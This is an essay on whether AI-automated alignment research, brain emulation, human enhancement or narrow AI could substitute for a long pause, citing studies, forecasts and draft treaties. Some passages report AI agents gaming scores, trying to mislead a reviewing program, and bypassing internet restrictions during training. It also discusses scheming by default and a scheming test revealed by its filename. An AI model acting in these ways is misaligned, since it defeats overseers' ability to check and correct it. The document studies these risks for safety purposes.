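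### Errors that nobody catches

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automating alignment research could fail even if the AI never tries to sabotage it. They expect the AIs doing this research to help decide whether each new generation of AI is safe, and they worry that the resulting safety assessments could be convincing but wrong.

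Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, it might put a secret test for scheming (covertly pursuing hidden goals) in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

Another reason is that studies by copies of the same AI may all be wrong together. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is scheming, and each of ten studies makes the odds of innocence three times as high. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000, since $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. But suppose that all ten depend on one assumption, and that there is a 10% chance that it is false and the studies show nothing. The chance of scheming is then

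$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{59{,}050} \approx 0.05,$$

or about 5%. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly 3,000, although every study was carried out correctly.

Enhanced or emulated people could make this mistake too. But the risk of it is a good argument for doing at least some of the work in another science, where experiments can reveal researchers' errors without catastrophe. If ten studies by the same AI all recommend a bad lens, the laboratory gets a blurred picture. Bowkis and colleagues fear that the corresponding error in alignment would become apparent only after developers had released a dangerous model.

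### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tested how well AI does alignment research when people can score the results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A method's score was the share of the gap between the two models' abilities that it closed. According to Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, two people closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Claude agents then closed 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about seven times as many as two people working eight hours a day for a week.

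In August 2026, Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

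If a model scored $b$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the method closed a fraction

$$c = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

of the gap. A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closed half of it. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that failed completely on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

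The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the faults did not disappear, and in comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only about 23% to 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people could not see a score and try again, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 attempts and so was partly luck. For three of the faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result does show that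 agents can search many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour Anthropic paid the people.

Most of the methods were variations on published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier research. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

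A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number could be higher, because the count includes only cheating that the monitor detected.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this audit, so 65% probably overstates how well aligned the model was in general.

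These experiments are evidence against the claim that alignment offers nothing to train on. For a known fault with good benchmarks, an AI can find a treatment and people can check that it works. But although the task was narrow, the agents were general models that had read about deception and could write software, so they offer none of the safety a developer might hope for from narrow competence. The experiments also don't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection, because nobody has a benchmark for a fault that appears only in a superintelligence.

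### Agents on open-ended questions

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question, from researchers at the AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credit for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

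They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But the agents dropped the ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

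An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it repeated one project, though it ran out of money in just over two days. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) likewise concludes that current research agents are more like "engineering optimizers" than fully autonomous researchers.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon get out of control. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. Still, the graders were confident and gave specific reviews, and the researchers published most of the material for others to judge.

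The case studies show that these agents were far from alignment MVPs, even for research that people can test by experiment, but they don't show that the plan is impossible. The experts easily recognised the bad papers, whereas Bowkis and colleagues fear errors that go undetected. If experts can recognise bad research of this kind, developers can use those experts' judgements to train better agents.

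The results also give no reason to prefer the detour if a general agent would run it. An agent that abandons a good hypothesis about language models after one weak test would probably do the same with a good hypothesis about neurons. The detour avoids this weakness only when people plan the research and use AI for tasks such as tracing cells.

### A danger common to both plans

Some researchers have a more serious objection. They think any AI able to do science at the level of the best people would scheme by default. In a version that Carlsmith cites and Soares broadly endorses, good researchers keep asking what they are trying to achieve and why, and an AI that does the same might conclude that it wants something its developers never intended. If so, an AI directing a brain-emulation project would be as dangerous as one directing alignment research, though a system like AlphaFold would not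 be, because its task doesn't require reasoning about the purpose of the research.

Carlsmith notes that the argument implies strong predictions about how much science people can get from AI that doesn't scheme, though he does not examine the argument in depth. Automated experiments could help test these predictions. If the experiments revealed scheming, they might also persuade governments to impose the long pause that human enhancement requires.

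## Whether the technology would arrive in time, and what else it would speed up

How long people would have to pause AI development depends on when the new technology arrives and how much it speeds up alignment research. Suppose alignment would take $A$ years with present methods, and a technology that arrives after $D$ years makes researchers $k$ times as fast. By then they have done $D$ years of the work, so they finish in year

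$$T = D + \frac{A-D}{k}.$$

If $A = 40$, $D = 15$ and $k = 5$, the last 25 years of work take five, and researchers finish in year 20. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in year 10, somebody has to hold it back for ten years, instead of the thirty needed without the technology. However much the technology speeds up the work, it can't remove the need for a pause, because it arrives five years after dangerous AI would.

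The table shows the year in which researchers finish for other values, still with $A = 40$.

| Technology arrives in | $k = 1.5$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 28.3 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| Year 15 | 31.7 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| Year 30 | 36.7 | 32.0 | 30.2 |

If the technology makes researchers $k$ times as fast, getting it one year sooner saves $1 - 1/k$ years. That is four months if $k$ is 1.5 and nearly ten months if $k$ is 5. Raising $k$ saves less time when $k is already large. If the technology arrives in year 15, raising $k$ from 1.5 to 5 saves almost twelve years, while raising it from 5 to 50 saves four and a half. A project that expects a fivefold speed-up should therefore usually try to deliver it sooner rather than make it stronger. A weaker technology can also lead to an earlier finish if it arrives early enough. Researchers who become 1.5 times as fast in year 5 finish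 before those who become fifty times as fast in year 30.

The model assumes that today's researchers would eventually succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this and hope that enhanced people could succeed instead, so their plan would finish at $D + E$, where $E$ is the time the enhanced researchers need. If the enhanced researchers are ready in year 35 and need twenty years, they finish in year 55.

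### Forecasts for general AI and for the technologies

Forecasters disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed the evidence for early dates in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reported that forecasters with good records gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. In July 2026, the median forecasts on the site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later medians, 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with outstanding forecasting records, assuming AGI arrives this century.

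The gap is partly due to different definitions. The institute's forecasters considered an AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but an AI could be dangerous well before that. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute also thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The next table compares the Metaculus date for general AI and the institute's date for experts with estimates for the candidate technologies.

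| Technology | Possible arrival | Wait if general AI comes in 2032 | Wait if general AI comes in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified security software | Within a few years, for small systems | None | None |
| Modestly better microscopes and computers | Within a few years | None | None |
| Human brain emulation | Late 2040s | About 15 years | None |
| Researchers enhanced as embryos | 2051 to 2061, allowing 25 years to grow up | 19 to 29 years | 1 to 11 years |
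| Molecular manufacturing | 2080s or later at the current pace | At least 50 years | At least 30 years |

These are rough guesses about when each technology would arrive, and the alignment work would come after that. The pattern is still discouraging, because the technologies that could arrive by 2032 offer modest gains, and those that might transform alignment research arrive much later. Someone whose median forecast for AI is 2050 can make a reasonable case for funding emulation without a pause, but should still allow for a real chance that AI comes much sooner.

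### General models may reach the science first

General AI could also make a single-domain project redundant before it became dangerous. General models already direct protein design and lead in mathematics.

Suppose a specialised AI could predict how neurons behave in 2029, and a general model could do it equally well in 2031. The specialised system can then bring emulation forward by two years at most, because after 2031 any laboratory could use the general model. With $k = 5$, getting emulation two years earlier would finish the alignment work about 1.6 years sooner, which may not justify building a separate system. The recordings used to train it would still be useful, though, since a general model would need them too. A project worried about redundancy should therefore fund recordings before specialised software.

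The objection assumes that people can use the general model safely and legally. If governments stopped the development of stronger general models but allowed specialised ones, those might be the only AI still improving. The proposal makes most sense under such a policy, which would also provide the time it needs.

### Technologies that bring dangerous AI closer

A technology that speeds up alignment research can still make things worse if it speeds up dangerous AI more. Under Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and hastening those that protect against them. If dangerous AI would arrive in year $B$, a pause must cover the gap $T - B$, and a technology helps only if it makes that gap smaller.

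If faster chips arrive in year 5 and make alignment researchers 1.1 times as fast, the researchers finish in year 36.8 instead of year 40. But if the same chips bring dangerous AI forward from year 10 to year 6, the gap between dangerous AI and the end of the alignment work grows from 30 years to 30.8. The chips then do slight harm, even though they speed up alignment research.

Faster chips would also weaken a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty in full. The treaty would restrict research on more efficient AI chips because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Aguirre warns that as hardware improves, a limit on computing power applies to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single processors. Better algorithms also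 make such a limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run within a fixed limit could achieve in five years what would take 243 times as much computation today ($3^5 = 243$).

Brain research carries a similar risk, because it might produce neuromorphic AI before it produces an emulation. Scher and colleagues list brain-inspired AI and connectomics among the fields their treaty could restrict if those fields seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The treaty might therefore bar an emulation project from some of its own research.

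Biological tools pose a different risk because people can misuse them without any general AI. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* points out that a rich criminal can already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but has to find experts and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. A capable AI tool could supply the expertise without needing to be persuaded. Aguirre would therefore regulate an expert virology system more strictly, even if it were narrow and took no actions of its own. That seems right, and it means a biology model built for human enhancement would need to be guarded like a dangerous laboratory.

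By this test, verified software and other defences are among the better candidates, because they make attacks harder without doing much to improve AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough, because attackers may find weapons that are cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against, and even defences that eventually succeed may come too late. This is a strong objection to relying on defences alone, but not a reason to leave critical software unprotected during a pause.

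### Proposals that restrict general AI but allow narrow AI

Aguirre thinks the worst danger comes from AI that combines high autonomy, wide generality and expert-level intelligence. Under his proposal, developers of AI with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. They would also need government approval of a safety plan before training. AlphaFold counts as strong only in intelligence, so its developers could train it without permission, though they might have to show that it was safe to release. Separately, he would ban every model trained with more than $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, which was more than any developer had used when he wrote, and limit how fast a model could run.

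The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is much stricter. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, which is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Smaller runs above $10^{22}$ would need approval and monitoring. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and moves any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored buildings. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after, among other things, alignment researchers have a years-long record of success.

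The treaty explicitly permits and encourages AI research for applications such as materials science and drug discovery, as long as the work doesn't advance general abilities. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty's technical body could also authorise special training runs for narrow medical or safety purposes. *Article VIII* of the harsher version in *If Anyone Builds It* contains no exception for applications and restricts research into every kind of AI beyond machine learning.

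Even the milder version would interfere with several of the candidate technologies. An AI would be allowed to design a crystal for a microscope's detector but not one for a faster AI chip. Fifty emulated researchers running at normal speed would need about a million H100s, and inspectors would have to confirm that the chips were running the emulations and not training AI. Without better chips, the emulations could not run much faster. So the treaty would give researchers more time to develop emulation but limit how much emulation could speed up research.

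The Future of Life Institute launched a shorter public statement on 22 October 2025 that left such details open (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. The statement doesn't mention narrow AI, but Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, presents controllable tools for health, energy and education as the alternative.

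Microsoft has a commercial plan that sounds close to the single-domain proposal. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, formed a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes this as systems that address particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific". Fortune (2025) quotes Suleyman rejecting "narratives about a race to AGI". The team planned to start with medical diagnosis. Suleyman saw a path to medical superintelligence within two to three years, according to a Reuters report relayed in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reports that one Microsoft system reached 85% accuracy on complex published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors.

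But Microsoft is also building general models. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported at the launch that the company wanted frontier models, meaning models as capable as any in existence. In 2026 Microsoft released its first reasoning model, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*, and Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) describes plans to tune its own frontier models for particular industries. Tuning a general model for medicine improves its medical skills but doesn't remove its other abilities. Microsoft's plan is therefore more a commitment to products with narrow uses than to models with narrow abilities, and it doesn't restrain any other company.

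### Pausing and pacing in late 2026

AI companies have begun to pause some of their own work, but only for limited purposes. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models. OpenAI plans to resume once it is confident in additional safeguards, so the pause could end long before anyone solves alignment.

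In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

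None of these agreements caps training or treats narrow AI differently from general AI. MIRI expects countries to approach a treaty in stages, starting with joint commitments, limited information sharing and secure channels between officials. The two governments are near the start of this process, and a pause of ten years or more would require something like the full treaty.

### What counts as narrow

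Critics object that nobody can draw a clear legal line around narrow AI. Aguirre defines it as AI that its developers designed and trained specifically for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. He admits that making a system much stronger in one of his three properties tends to strengthen the others. For example, driving is nominally one task, but a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably. Aguirre also expects developers to spend perhaps half of a computing budget on general training and the rest on one field. The resulting system would be superhuman in that field and nearly human-level in most others, so it would not be narrow in the sense the alignment proposal needs.

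Limits on computation avoid some of these arguments. AlphaFold used roughly $10^{20}$ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and far below even the level at which MIRI's treaty requires monitoring. Regulators could leave systems of that size alone and examine only larger ones. But a limit on each training run would miss a group of small specialist models that together had broad abilities. Aguirre's accounting method covers this case better, because it adds up the computation behind every model that contributed to an output. A small model can still be dangerous in a field like virology, so regulators would also need a list of sensitive subjects.

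### Enforcement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Either pause would be far too short for emulation or enhancement.

MIRI argues that a coalition could succeed even if some countries refused to join, provided it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, which helps inspectors. A group that hid 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the draft treaty's $10^{24}$ limit. The coalition would begin with sanctions and other pressure, but the draft also allows cyberattacks or military strikes on a superintelligence project if other methods fail.

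Illegal research is harder to find than chips, so the draft also relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Its authors accept that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that uncontrolled development is more likely to lead to tyranny because it could leave a handful of people in charge of a superintelligence. This comparison is fair only if the coalition is willing to give up its powers when the danger has passed.

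The draft may also be out of date. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on how new ones were trained. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports the company's own estimate. If that estimate is roughly right, inspectors would also have to watch what existing models do, which would be more intrusive and might not be reliable.

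### What people would give up

Stopping general AI would delay some cures, and people who might have lived would die. Aguirre acknowledges this harm. He replies that specialised tools could still greatly speed up the work of existing scientists, and that society can build general AI later if it waits, but might not be able to recover if it loses control of it. This reply is convincing if the risk of catastrophe is substantial, but much less so to someone who thinks the risk is tiny.

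A halt would also deprive alignment researchers of stronger general models. Scher and colleagues concede that a much more cautious industry might succeed in automating alignment research, but they call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on this. Early general AI may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger AI may not be aligned or controllable. Carlsmith would rather save a pause for the period when AI can help most. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. If they are right, the pause has to begin before AI can do the work Carlsmith wants it to do.
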